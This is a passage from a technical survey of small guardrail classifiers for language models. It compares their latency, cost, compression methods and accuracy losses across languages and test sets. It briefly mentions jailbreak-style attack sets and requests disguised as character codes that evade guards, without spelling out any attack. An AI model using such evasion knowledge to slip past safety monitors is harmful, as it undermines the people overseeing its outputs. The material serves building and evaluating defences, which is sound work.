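| Requests per second | 50 | about 160 |
| Cost per million requests at $3 per GPU-hour | $17 | about $5 |

In a test of single requests, the 8B guard would be twice as fast as the 0.6B guard. But at 80 requests per second, the 8B guard would need two GPUs instead of one, because its queue would keep growing on a single GPU.

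The costs in the last row are for a GPU that is always busy. An operator with little traffic pays mostly for idle time, so a small guard saves money mainly if it runs on cheaper hardware or shares a GPU with another model.

### The delay from checking replies

When a guard checks replies, its own latency may be a small part of the delay. Suppose the main model writes a 500-token reply at 50 tokens per second. Without an output guard, the user can start reading almost at once. If the operator withholds the reply until the guard has checked all of it, the user waits ten seconds for the main model to finish, and it hardly matters whether the guard then adds 5 ms or 40 ms.

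Checking a 500-token reply every 50 tokens cuts the initial wait to about a second, but the guard must run ten times. If its template and the user's prompt total 500 tokens, it processes 7,750 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single check at the end. Prefix caching removes most of the repeated processing, unless the template puts long instructions after the conversation.

A token-by-token guard, such as the Stream version of Qwen3Guard, avoids rereading the text and can stop a reply sooner, but it must read its weights again for each token. Checking a single 500-token reply this way would take an 8B guard about 2.7 seconds of GPU time, compared with roughly 20 ms to read all 500 tokens at once. The method therefore best suits operators who can batch many replies being written at the same time.

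### The comparison by Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA

Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA to compare guard models, including NVIDIA's own, and measured accuracy and latency separately. For accuracy, each model classified 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets.

To measure latency, Artificial Analysis had each model classify a fixed set of 450 prompts, 150 from each benchmark set. It sent requests one at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. The models ran on NVIDIA B200-class GPUs with the serving programs vLLM or SGLang. Each request was timed on the machine that served the model, so the results exclude network delays.

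The exception was OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is available only as a hosted service. Artificial Analysis timed it through OpenAI's endpoint, so its latency also includes network time and any queueing at OpenAI, and it depends on hardware that OpenAI chose. Comparing that latency with the others does not show which model needs less computation.

Hosted services can give unexpected timings. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered harmless prompts faster with the detailed prompt (0.42 seconds) than with the simple one (0.58 seconds), although the detailed prompt is longer and asks for more output. Changing server load is a likely reason. Kumar and colleagues list hosted services and open models in the same latency column. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guards, and its products were among the fastest.

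Artificial Analysis tested NVIDIA's 4B reasoning guard and Granite Guardian 4.1 with and without reasoning, which makes its test well suited to measuring how much inference time reasoning adds. Each model's size and hardware stay the same in both runs, so the extra time comes almost entirely from the longer output.

The test is less informative about other costs:

- It times the full response. A guard that gives its verdict first and its categories afterwards gets no credit for the early verdict.
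- It sends one request at a time, so it does not measure throughput. Artificial Analysis names throughput as something that future benchmarks should report.
- It covers only prompts, so it leaves out the delay from holding back replies.

### Borrowed timings in the LEG paper

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, report some of the lowest latencies of any guard for LEG, a family of small encoders that classify a prompt and mark the words that led to the classification. They timed LEG on an H100 GPU, running the WildGuardMix test set one prompt at a time. They timed three rival models the same way but took the other latencies from the papers on two other guards, DuoGuard and GuardReasoner.

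| Guard | Size | Time per input | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG xs | 22M | 7.8 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| LEG base | 86M | 8.3 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| LEG large | 304M | 14.6 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22M | 9.2 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 86M | 9.5 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 770M | 32.0 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| DuoGuard | 500M | 16.5 ms | DuoGuard paper |
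| GuardReasoner | 1B–8B | 26.7–35.8 ms | GuardReasoner paper |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 57.9 ms | DuoGuard paper |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 58.9 ms | DuoGuard paper |

LEG large has 14 times as many parameters as LEG xs but takes less than twice as long. The arithmetic for a 22M model and a 500-token prompt would take well under a tenth of a millisecond on the GPU assumed earlier. Nearly all of the 7.8 ms must therefore be fixed overhead, such as preparing the text and starting each operation on the GPU. Replacing the 86M version with the 22M version would save only half a millisecond per request, unless batching spread the overhead over many requests.

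Islam and Surdeanu consider the borrowed figures fair because the other papers also used an H100. But results can differ even on the same kind of GPU. Wen and colleagues also timed the 2B ShieldGemma on an H100 and got 33 ms instead of 58 ms.

The GuardReasoner figures are even harder to compare. This guard generates its reasoning before the verdict, and an 8B model on an H100 can generate only about six tokens in 36 ms if it handles one request at a time. The published times are probably the total time for large batches divided by the number of prompts. If so, a single user would wait much longer, and LEG's latency advantage is larger than the threefold difference Islam and Surdeanu report. The figures would also not show which guard has higher throughput, because LEG ran without batching.

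The same caution applies to memory. The paper calls LEG xs about 75 times more memory-efficient than GuardReasoner because it used 1 GB against 78 GB. But the weights of a 1B to 8B model take only 2 to 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory for the cache, and an H100 has 80 GB, so the 78 GB is probably what the software reserved and much more than the guard needed.

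### Combining speed and accuracy in one score

*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the guard maker White Circle, ranks guards by an "integral score". This score is the product of a guard's F1 scores, reduced for errors during the evaluation and for slow responses. The speed factor is 1 for the fastest response time and falls to 0.7 at the slowest acceptable one. A guard that made no mistakes but exceeded the time limit would score 0.7.

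This score assumes that every operator would make the same trade between speed and accuracy. With three F1 scores, for example, a guard that got 0.89 on each at top speed would tie with a guard that had perfect F1 scores at the slowest speed. An operator who reviews posts overnight would prefer the more accurate guard. In a live chat, a guard that takes ten times the time limit may be useless, but the score penalizes it no more than a guard that barely exceeds the limit. White Circle also ranks its own guards with this score, and reports that they beat ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tools.

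Wen and colleagues use a simpler score, which has no limit on the reward for speed:

efficiency-adjusted F1 = F1 × 1000 / latency in milliseconds

Wen and colleagues' own 4B guard, PolicyGuard, scores 38.9, with an F1 of 0.88 and a latency of 22.5 ms, and would do well under most ways of combining F1 and latency. But by the same formula, ShieldGemma (2B) scores 10.2 with an F1 of only 0.33, while Llama 3.3 (70B) scores 2.9 with an F1 of 0.89. Few operators would choose a guard with such a low F1 just because it is fast. Running a guard on a GPU that is twice as fast would also double its score, although Wen and colleagues describe the score as comparable across hardware.

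Speed and accuracy are usually better kept separate. An operator can set a maximum latency and budget, rule out the guards that exceed either, and compare recall and false positive rates among the rest. Artificial Analysis similarly advises using speed and cost mostly to choose between guards that are already accurate enough, but notes that a strict deadline or high volume can rule out the most accurate ones.

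### What a cost figure should state

To make a figure for latency or throughput comparable with others, an evaluator should state:

- **Hardware:** the model and number of GPUs, and whether the time includes a network connection.
- **Precision:** the number of bits per weight. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the amount of data that the GPU reads for each output token.
- **Batch size:** how many requests the guard handled at once, or how many arrived per second. A total time divided by the number of inputs should not be called latency.
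- **Input length:** the number of tokens including the template, and whether the software cached the shared part.
- **Output length:** how many tokens the guard wrote, and whether the clock stopped at the verdict or at the end of the response.
- **Serving software:** the program and version, and any limit on output tokens.
- **Spread:** the median and a high percentile as well as the average, especially for a guard that reasons about only some messages.

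## How a smaller guardrail model is made

A guard costs less to run if it has fewer weights, stores each weight in fewer bits, or classifies content without generating text. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large guard, remove parts of a trained network, or train a small model on labelled examples, many of them written by another language model. Most lightweight guards combine several of these methods.

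### Distillation: the small YuFeng-XGuard

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible label, rather than from one correct label per example, as a guard does in ordinary training. If the teacher assigns 55% to hacking and 43% to malicious code, the student can learn that the two categories are close in this case, which a single label would not show.

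Alibaba-AAIG trained its 8B guard first and then used it as the teacher for the 0.6B version. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes a training objective that combines two measures of the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q. Both are forms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

reverse KL = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

The sums run over all the tokens that the guard could generate next, including the category codes. Both measures are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly. A small model usually can't match the teacher on every input, so it matters which mismatches each measure penalizes most. Forward KL is high when the student gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL is high when the student gives a lot of probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

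The next table compares two imperfect students on one prompt. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Hacking | Malicious code | Safe | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | **0.28** | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | **0.31** |

Student A has a lower forward KL than student B because it covers both of the teacher's likely categories, even though it also gives 30% probability to "safe". Under reverse KL, student B scores better because it does not give "safe" too much probability, although it nearly ignores malicious code.

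The choice can change verdicts. At 0.5, the threshold Alibaba-AAIG uses for prompts, the teacher and student B flag this prompt, while student A passes it. At 0.8, the threshold for replies, the teacher and student A would pass it, but student B would flag it because student B is overconfident. This is a reason to combine the two measures, although *YuFeng-XGuard* does not give their weights.

The student also learns to write explanations from the teacher. Too much weight on forward KL tends to make these explanations poor, because the student spreads probability over words to which the teacher gives very low probability. Too much weight on reverse KL makes them less varied.

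The 0.6B guard's average F1 is within a point of its teacher's on both prompts and replies. The two also score similarly on individual test sets. On the over-blocking set OR-Bench, they score 41.8 and 41.9, and no other guard in the comparison scores above 37. A student model this similar to its teacher will probably make the same mistakes too.

Alibaba-AAIG trained its 8B guard, but not the 0.6B model, to follow policies supplied at run time. It had a larger model write new rules for existing examples, and some of these rules reversed the original verdict, so the 8B guard had to learn to apply the rule it was given. Alibaba-AAIG offers the template's policy section only for the 8B guard, so the online shop that added a rule against hunting tools would need that version. The 0.6B model may lack this ability more because of its training data than its size, but Alibaba-AAIG did not test a small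 model trained on changing rules.

### Pruning and quantisation: Llama Guard on a phone

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta made a guardrail model small enough to run on a phone. Meta started from the general-purpose model Llama 3.2 1B and reduced its size in four steps, training it as a guardrail model along the way.

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
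| Starting model, 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of 16 layers and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Store the weights of the linear layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input vocabulary table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output vocabulary to 20 tokens | 0.44 GB |

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. To find expendable layers, Fedorov and colleagues ran training data through the model and measured the cosine similarity between what went into each layer and what came out. A layer whose output is nearly the same as its input does little, so removing it should do little damage. (The paper says layers with low similarity can go, but this must be a slip, since low similarity means that the layer changed its input a lot.)

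They also narrowed the part of each layer that processes each token separately, from 8,192 internal units to 6,400. They removed the units with the lowest average squared output, assuming that these matter less. They then trained the model further so that the remaining parts could adjust.

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. With four bits, each weight is stored as one of 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7. The weights are divided into groups of 256, and each group has its own scale, equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. If the largest absolute weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 divided by this scale is 2.35, which rounds to 2. When the guard runs, it uses 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 in place of 0.047. One unusually large weight increases the scale, so the whole group is rounded more coarsely.

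If developers round the weights only after training, these errors can add up. Fedorov and colleagues therefore rounded the weights during training, so that the model could learn ones that still worked after rounding. They found that they could wait until after training to round the vocabulary table, which turns input tokens into numbers.

The last cut is possible only because a guard model needs few different output tokens. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000, but Llama Guard needs only "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 harm categories, and four tokens for formatting. Removing the rest shrinks the output layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000. The guard still accepts any text as input, but it can no longer write an explanation.

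Meta also used distillation, with Llama Guard 3 (8B) as the teacher. This raised F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training. On a Motorola Razr, the finished model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second.

The next table gives F1 and, after the slash, the false positive rate, both in percent, for five of the nine languages in Meta's internal test.

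| Language | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 / 4.0 | 89.9 / 9.0 | 90.4 / 8.4 |
| French | 94.3 / 3.6 | 93.9 / 1.2 | 87.3 / 7.2 |
| German | 87.7 / 3.2 | 85.1 / 6.0 | 84.7 / 13.5 |
| Portuguese | 86.0 / 6.0 | 79.8 / 10.8 | 84.4 / 11.2 |
| Hindi | 87.1 / 5.0 | 81.5 / 8.8 | 78.2 / 10.4 |

In English, the compressed guard scores half a point higher than the ordinary 1B version. The gain from distillation is larger than that lead, so compression without a teacher would probably have left the guard slightly behind.

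The losses are easier to see outside English. Fedorov and colleagues' table shows an equal or better F1 in only four of the eight other languages, though they claim five. The false positive rate rose in six of the eight, more than doubling in German, and improved in none.

The scores also come from a test set that Meta built around its own harm categories. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary 1B guard averages an F1 of only 45.2 on six public English test sets. Those sets follow other policies, but the gap is a reason not to expect an F1 near 90 elsewhere.

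Meta recommends the 8B guard wherever developers have the resources to run it. It also warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election content may require current facts, which a guard running alone on a phone cannot look up.

### HarmAug: an encoder trained on generated prompts

Pruning keeps the original kind of network. A developer can save more by distilling a large guard into an encoder. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, used Llama Guard 3 (8B) as the teacher and DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters, as the student. The student learned from the teacher and from the labels in the training data at the same time:

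loss = (1 − λ) × forward KL + λ × cross-entropy with the dataset's label

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct label. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the teacher and the dataset equal weight.

The student was first trained on the training portion of WildGuardMix, but the harmful prompts there had too little variety, so it overfitted. The researchers had a 2B language model write 100,000 more harmful prompts. One model then wrote a refusal to each prompt and another wrote a harmful answer, and the teacher labelled the prompt alone and with each reply. A clustering program found 65 groups of similar prompts in the original data and 332 after the addition.

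The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for the teacher and for the student trained with and without the generated prompts.

| Test set | Teacher (8B) | Student, original data | Student, with generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.7 | 78.7 | 87.9 |
| ToxicChat | 48.2 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| HarmBench | 90.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

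The generated prompts helped on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, which contain only prompts, and made little difference on the other two benchmarks. They improved the student's ranking of harmful items above harmless ones more than they improved its verdicts. Average F1 rose from 72.7 to 73.6. The teacher scored 70.8 and the 7B WildGuard scored 74.8.

Nearly all of the student's lead over its teacher, Llama Guard 3, comes from ToxicChat, where the teacher does badly. The teacher scores slightly higher on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, although the paper's text states that the student has the best score on OpenAI Moderation. The student also trained on data from the same source as the WildGuardMix test.

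Lee and colleagues got the best results when they rounded the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1, which turns forward KL into ordinary cross-entropy with the teacher's verdict as the label. The detailed probabilities that are supposed to make distillation useful did not help here, perhaps because a two-way verdict contains much less detail than YuFeng-XGuard's 29 categories.

The type of network also mattered. After the same training, Qwen2, a 494-million-parameter model that normally generates text, averaged an F1 of 69.1, lower than the large DeBERTa, an encoder with fewer parameters. But encoders also lose accuracy as they shrink. A 71-million-parameter DeBERTa averaged 64.4 and scored almost 20 points lower than the large one on ToxicChat.

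The student returns one probability of harm, so it loses Llama Guard's harm categories and written policy. DeBERTa's standard input limit is 512 tokens, so an operator has to shorten a long conversation or check it in pieces.

Retraining the encoder to recognise a new attack can be quick. At first, neither the student nor the teacher could detect harmful requests disguised as character codes. After 200 training steps that included examples of this attack, the student detected most of these requests, while Llama Guard 3 still had difficulty. The dataset has only 25 pairs of prompts and replies, so this is weak evidence about other attacks.

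### LEG: marking the words behind a verdict

LEG, the encoder family for which Islam and Surdeanu reported low latencies, still gives a limited explanation by marking the words that led to its verdict. Two small classifiers share the encoder's hidden states. One labels each token as safe or unsafe, and the other classifies the whole prompt from a weighted average of the states, using weights learned in training.

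Public safety datasets have labels only for whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu had to create labels for individual words. They asked GPT-4o-mini why a prompt was safe and which words showed it, then asked why the same prompt was unsafe. One of the two questions always contained a false assumption. They kept the word labels only if the model's output contradicted the false assumption and agreed with the true one, and they used only the words that appeared in both answers. This gave them word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

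Training combines the errors of both classifiers. It also increases the penalty for some errors, using how often each word occurs in safe and unsafe contexts:

loss = [1 + δ × (1 − p)^γ] × cross-entropy

Here p is the probability that LEG gives to the correct label, δ measures how one-sided the word's usage is, and γ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as p rises. For δ = 0.8 and γ = 2 (invented values), the penalty raises the loss by 65% if p is 0.1 but by only 0.2% if p is 0.95. If a word's label goes against its usual use, as with "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process, δ is zero, so there is no extra penalty.

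The extra terms seem to contribute little. The full version did better than a version without them in 22 of 36 comparisons, and chance alone would give about 18.

The training data had a much larger effect. The table shows the F1 of the largest LEG for each combination of training and test set.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
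| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

LEG, a small encoder, scores close to much larger guards when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. One of those larger guards, the 7B-parameter WildGuard, scores 88.9 on WildGuardMix. When LEG is trained on a different dataset, it scores 6 to 20 points lower on the same test sets. Its false positive rate on XSTest also depends on the training set. The largest LEG flags 1.6% of the safe prompts after training on WildGuardMix but 22% after training on Aegis 2.0.

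The marked words affect the verdict. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the word that LEG was most confident about, its F1 on Aegis 2.0 fell from 87.8 to 66.1. They take this as proof that the explanations are faithful. However, hiding "kill" in a harmful request may make the request harmless, and any good classifier would then change its verdict. Hiding the same words from a second classifier would help separate the effect of changing the request from LEG's own reliance on those words.

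LEG can show which words triggered a block, such as "steal personal data", but it can't identify which rule the prompt broke or explain how an exemption applies. It checks only prompts and was tested mainly in English. It can also perform worse on topics missing from its training data. When all copyright examples were removed from that data, its F1 on copyright prompts fell from 87.3 to 62.2, though its scores on three other topics barely fell when their examples were removed.

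### GLiGuard: several judgements in one pass

LEG and HarmAug have fixed outputs. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder with about 300 million parameters that receives the text along with a schema, which lists the tasks and their possible labels. The encoder scores the labels for all the tasks in one pass. It can judge whether the prompt and the reply are harmful, name the kinds of harm, identify the jailbreak strategy, and detect whether the reply is a refusal.

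The paper reports that the model's F1 scores on nine benchmarks are competitive with those of guards 23 to 90 times larger, at 16 times the throughput. It also reports that the model is weak on harmless prompts that contain alarming words and on harmful requests framed as roleplay.

Because the labels are part of the input, an operator could in principle add a new one without retraining the model. But a label such as "medical advice" is much less precise than a written policy with definitions and exceptions. *GLiGuard* also leaves testing how well the guard handles other schemas to future work.

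*GLiNER Guard* (2026), a separate paper, also calls its models GLiGuard. The best of these encoders averages an F1 of 76.9, about 10 points above the earlier general-purpose encoder GLiNER2 Multi. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, the compact versions score 80.2 and WildGuard scores 81.5. Larger guards that generate text do better on replies and in multilingual tests.

### DuoGuard: a small model and an adversary

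DuoGuard is based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Deng and colleagues replaced its final layer with a classification head for 12 kinds of harm. They trained DuoGuard on examples that a second model generated to cause misclassifications, rather than training it to copy a larger guardrail model.

They began with about 2.1 million labelled examples from public sources, 81% of them in English. Training then repeats four steps:

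- An 8B language model without safety training writes eight new versions of an example in a chosen language, keeping its label.
- The classifier judges each version.
- The versions that it gets wrong go into the training set, and the developers train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
- The 8B model learns to prefer the kind of text that fooled the classifier.

The generator therefore tries to raise the classifier's error while the classifier tries to lower it:

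min over classifiers, max over generators: E[−log p(correct label)] − β × KL(generator, original generator)

E stands for the average over the generated texts. The KL term, weighted by β, limits how far the generator drifts from its original behaviour. Deng and colleagues prove that this contest settles into an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that both sides can adopt any probability distribution, which real networks can't, so it is weak evidence that the guard is accurate in practice.

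The generator can also make the classifier appear wrong by turning a harmful example into a harmless one that keeps the label "harmful". The classifier correctly labels the example harmless, but this counts as an error, and the mislabeled example goes into the training data. Deng and colleagues use filtering to limit such problems.

The table compares the F1 of the finished guard with that of Llama Guard 3 (8B) on English test sets.

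| Test set | DuoGuard (0.5B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| **Average** | **74.9** | **63.4** |

Without RTP-LX, DuoGuard's lead shrinks from 11.5 points to about 5. Llama Guard 3 does better on XSTest, so DuoGuard is not the obvious choice for an operator worried about over-blocking.

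Deng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the DuoGuard data, and it averaged 75.7. Meta's 1B guard, built on the same model, averaged 45.2 on the same tests. The 30-point gap must come from training, although part of it may reflect how closely each developer's labels match those of the test sets. Size made much less difference. A 1.5B DuoGuard scored 76.2, 1.3 points more than the 0.5B version.

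The method can add languages, but only those in which the generator writes well. Deng and colleagues tested English, French, German and Spanish, all widely used European languages. Training on one language also seems to improve results in related ones. When they trained without generated text, adding French examples raised F1 on a German translation of the OpenAI Moderation set by 12.9 points. The benefit may be smaller for a rare language with no close relatives in the training data.

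DuoGuard doesn't output explanations for its classifications. It also doesn't take a written policy as input, so adding a thirteenth category would require new examples and more training.

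## How much accuracy the smaller model loses

The larger of Deng and colleagues' two DuoGuard models is three times the size of the smaller, but their average F1 scores differ by only 1.3 points. The 0.6B versions of YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard show similarly small losses on general tests, although they have only about a thirteenth as many parameters as the 8B versions. The 0.6B versions lose much more accuracy in less common languages, and some lightweight models lack a function that the full model has.

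Comparing two sizes of model from one family is the best way to measure the loss, because the developer, the harm categories and much of the training data stay the same. The evaluator also has to test both sizes on the same items and read their verdicts the same way.

### YuFeng-XGuard at 8B and 0.6B

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives results for both sizes on the same sets and at the same thresholds. The table shows the average F1 for each task.

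| Task | 8B | 0.6B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts (10 sets) | 82.8 | 82.5 | 0.3 |
| General replies (7 sets) | 85.7 | 84.8 | 0.9 |
| Multilingual prompts (2 sets) | 83.9 | 80.8 | 3.1 |
| Multilingual replies (2 sets) | 83.8 | 80.7 | 3.1 |
| Attack prompts (3 sets) | 97.6 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Attack replies (1 set) | 82.3 | 79.6 | 2.7 |
| Safe-completion prompts (1 set) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 2.8 |
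| Safe-completion replies (1 set) | 80.8 | 78.1 | 2.7 |

The attack sets contain requests written to get past safety measures. The safe-completion set, S-Eval 2.0, tests whether a guard lets constructive answers through.

The smaller model loses the least accuracy on general prompts, and the average for that task is the headline result. On five of the other seven tasks, the loss is about ten times as large. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide for an operator who serves users in many languages or checks replies to disguised requests.

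The averages also combine larger differences on individual test sets that partly cancel out. On general replies, the 0.6B model scores 9.1 points lower than the 8B model on XSTest but 4.4 points higher on Think, a set that includes the written reasoning of other models. On general prompts, it scores higher than the 8B model on four of the ten sets.

A few points of F1 can mean many more mistakes when scores are high. The number of errors for each harmful item that the guard catches follows from F1:

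(FP + FN) / TP = 2 × (1 / F1 − 1)

On safe-completion prompts, the 8B model makes about 13 errors for every 100 harmful prompts it catches, and the 0.6B model makes about 20. On XSTest replies, the figures are 25 and 51, so the smaller model's error rate is about twice as high.

An operator that needs to set its own policies has to use the 8B model regardless of the accuracy difference, because the 0.6B model does not accept policies at run time.

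Alibaba-AAIG claims "strong efficiency-efficacy trade-offs" for the family, but *YuFeng-XGuard* contains no measurements of latency, throughput or memory. The smaller model needs about a thirteenth of the arithmetic, but it probably won't be thirteen times as fast. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured a small language model on an NVIDIA B300 GPU and attributed more than a millisecond per token to software and other overhead that doesn't shrink with the model. Adding one millisecond to the earlier worked example for an H100 gives 21 ms for an 8B guard's one-token verdict and 2.5 ms for a 0.6B guard's. The smaller guard would then be about eight times as fast for the verdict, but only four to five times as fast for each further token of explanation.

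### Qwen3Guard at 8B, 4B and 0.6B

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares three sizes, which helps to show where the loss begins. The F1 scores below use the team's best mode.

| Task | 8B | 4B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| English replies | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 84.6 | 80.8 |
| Chinese replies | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 85.0 | 81.6 | 74.8 |
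| Multilingual replies (PolyGuard) | 77.6 | 78.1 | 74.2 |

The 4B model loses less than a point on English and Chinese, and it scores slightly higher than the 8B model on Chinese and multilingual replies. It falls clearly behind only on multilingual prompts. These results therefore give an operator with mostly English or Chinese traffic little reason to pay for the 8B model.

The 0.6B model scores 1.9 points lower than the 8B model on English prompts and 10.2 points lower on multilingual ones. Using the best mode raises every model's score but hardly changes the gap. With one mode throughout, the gap on English prompts is 1.5 to 1.7 points.

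Alibaba-AAIG, a separate team, tested the same models on a different collection of test sets and found similarly small losses on general content. The 0.6B Qwen3Guard trailed the 8B version by about 2 points on general prompts and 2.3 to 2.5 points on general replies, depending on the mode.

Switching model families at the same size can raise scores more than choosing a larger model. On Alibaba-AAIG's general prompts, the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard scores 6.3 points higher than the 0.6B Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Most of this lead comes from OR-Bench and from S-Eval, which shares its origin with YuFeng-XGuard. Without those two sets, the lead is about 2 points, roughly the difference between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard in the full comparison.

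### Less common languages

RTP-LX shows the effect of language most clearly because it tests many languages. The next table gives F1 on its prompts for the 8B and 0.6B versions of three guards, with the Qwen3Guard models in strict mode. The last column averages the languages that the evaluators don't report separately.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 87.7 → 87.7 | 84.1 → 76.2 | 79.8 → 73.5 |
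| Qwen3Guard, generative | 92.1 → 90.2 | 88.4 → 75.7 | 83.9 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 92.6 → 91.1 | 81.2 → 71.7 | 81.9 → 61.5 |

All three small guards score within two points of the large ones in English but lose between 6 and 20 points in the less common languages. The Stream version loses the most. An operator who tested only in English would see almost no sign of these larger losses.

ShieldGemma, Google's 2024 model family, has the same pattern at larger sizes. In the Qwen team's tests, the 27B model scores slightly below the 9B model on English prompts (70.0 against 70.4), but leads by 61.4 to 55.4 on RTP-LX prompts. It also leads by 2.7 points on Chinese prompts and 4.0 on Chinese replies.

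The amount of training data in each language does not fully explain the losses. Arabic and Japanese each make up just under 5% of Qwen3Guard's training data, yet the 0.6B generative model loses 12.7 points in Arabic and 4.2 in Japanese. The Qwen team credits the underlying Qwen3 models for the guards' performance in languages with little safety data. If that is right, a small guard may do worse in Arabic because its underlying model was already weaker in Arabic before safety training.

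The loss also depends on the test. On PolyGuard's prompts, which cover fewer languages, the small YuFeng-XGuard trails the large one by only 0.8 points. An operator should therefore test the languages its users write in rather than rely on a multilingual average.

### Harmless content that sounds dangerous

On XSTest prompts, the 0.6B models also score lower than their 8B versions, by 2.8 points for YuFeng-XGuard and by about 5 points for Qwen3Guard in both modes.

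The results for replies are less certain. In Alibaba-AAIG's test, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard scores 80.4 on XSTest replies in loose mode, 8.9 points below the 8B model. In the Qwen team's own test, also in loose mode, it scores 91.3, 2.4 points below the 8B model. The smaller model's score therefore differs by 10.9 points between the two tests, more than the gap between the two models in either test, probably because the teams prepared the replies or their labels differently.

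On OR-Bench, the other over-blocking set, the loss depends on the model family. YuFeng-XGuard scores about 42 at both sizes, while Qwen3Guard in loose mode falls from 21.5 at 8B to 12.6 at 0.6B. If nearly all the errors on OR-Bench are false positives, the 8B Qwen3Guard flags about 7 harmless prompts for every harmful one, and the 0.6B version flags about 14.

Small guards may therefore over-block more, but the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard shows that this is not inevitable.

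### Rules the guard has not seen before

Applying a written policy seems to demand more of a small model than applying rules it learned in training. In *SingGuard*, Ant Group lists the cases where its 2B model trailed its 8B model most before distillation:

- new rules supplied at run time
- rules with exemptions
- rare kinds of harm
- cases in which the guard's reasoning has to overturn its first verdict.

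Ant Group then distilled the 8B model into the 2B one, using the 2B model's own answers so that the 8B model could correct the smaller model's typical mistakes. Ant Group says this improved the 2B model's rule-following, which is hard even for larger models. On tests with changing rules, SingGuard's slow mode was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

Alibaba-AAIG also ran two general-purpose Qwen3 models on its two tests of run-time rules. The results show how size and reasoning interact. The table gives F1 for new rules and for existing rules whose scope had widened or narrowed.

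| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Changed rules | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On new rules, the larger model is much more accurate than the smaller one if neither reasons first, but only slightly more accurate if both do. Letting the 8B model reason also improves accuracy more than replacing it with the 32B model, but it takes longer. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 32B model would take about 80 ms to give a one-token verdict on a 500-token input, while an 8B model that wrote 300 tokens of reasoning would take about 1.6 seconds.

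The scores for tests with changed rules and no reasoning are misleading. The 8B model caught 4% of the violations and the 32B model caught 95%, but half of each model's flags were wrong. If about half of the test items broke the rules, the 8B model flagged almost nothing, the 32B model flagged almost everything, and neither did better than guessing.

Extra parameters seem to help less at much larger sizes. In OpenAI's test with several policies at once, the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 2.7 points higher than the 20B version.

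### The claim that larger guards are no safer

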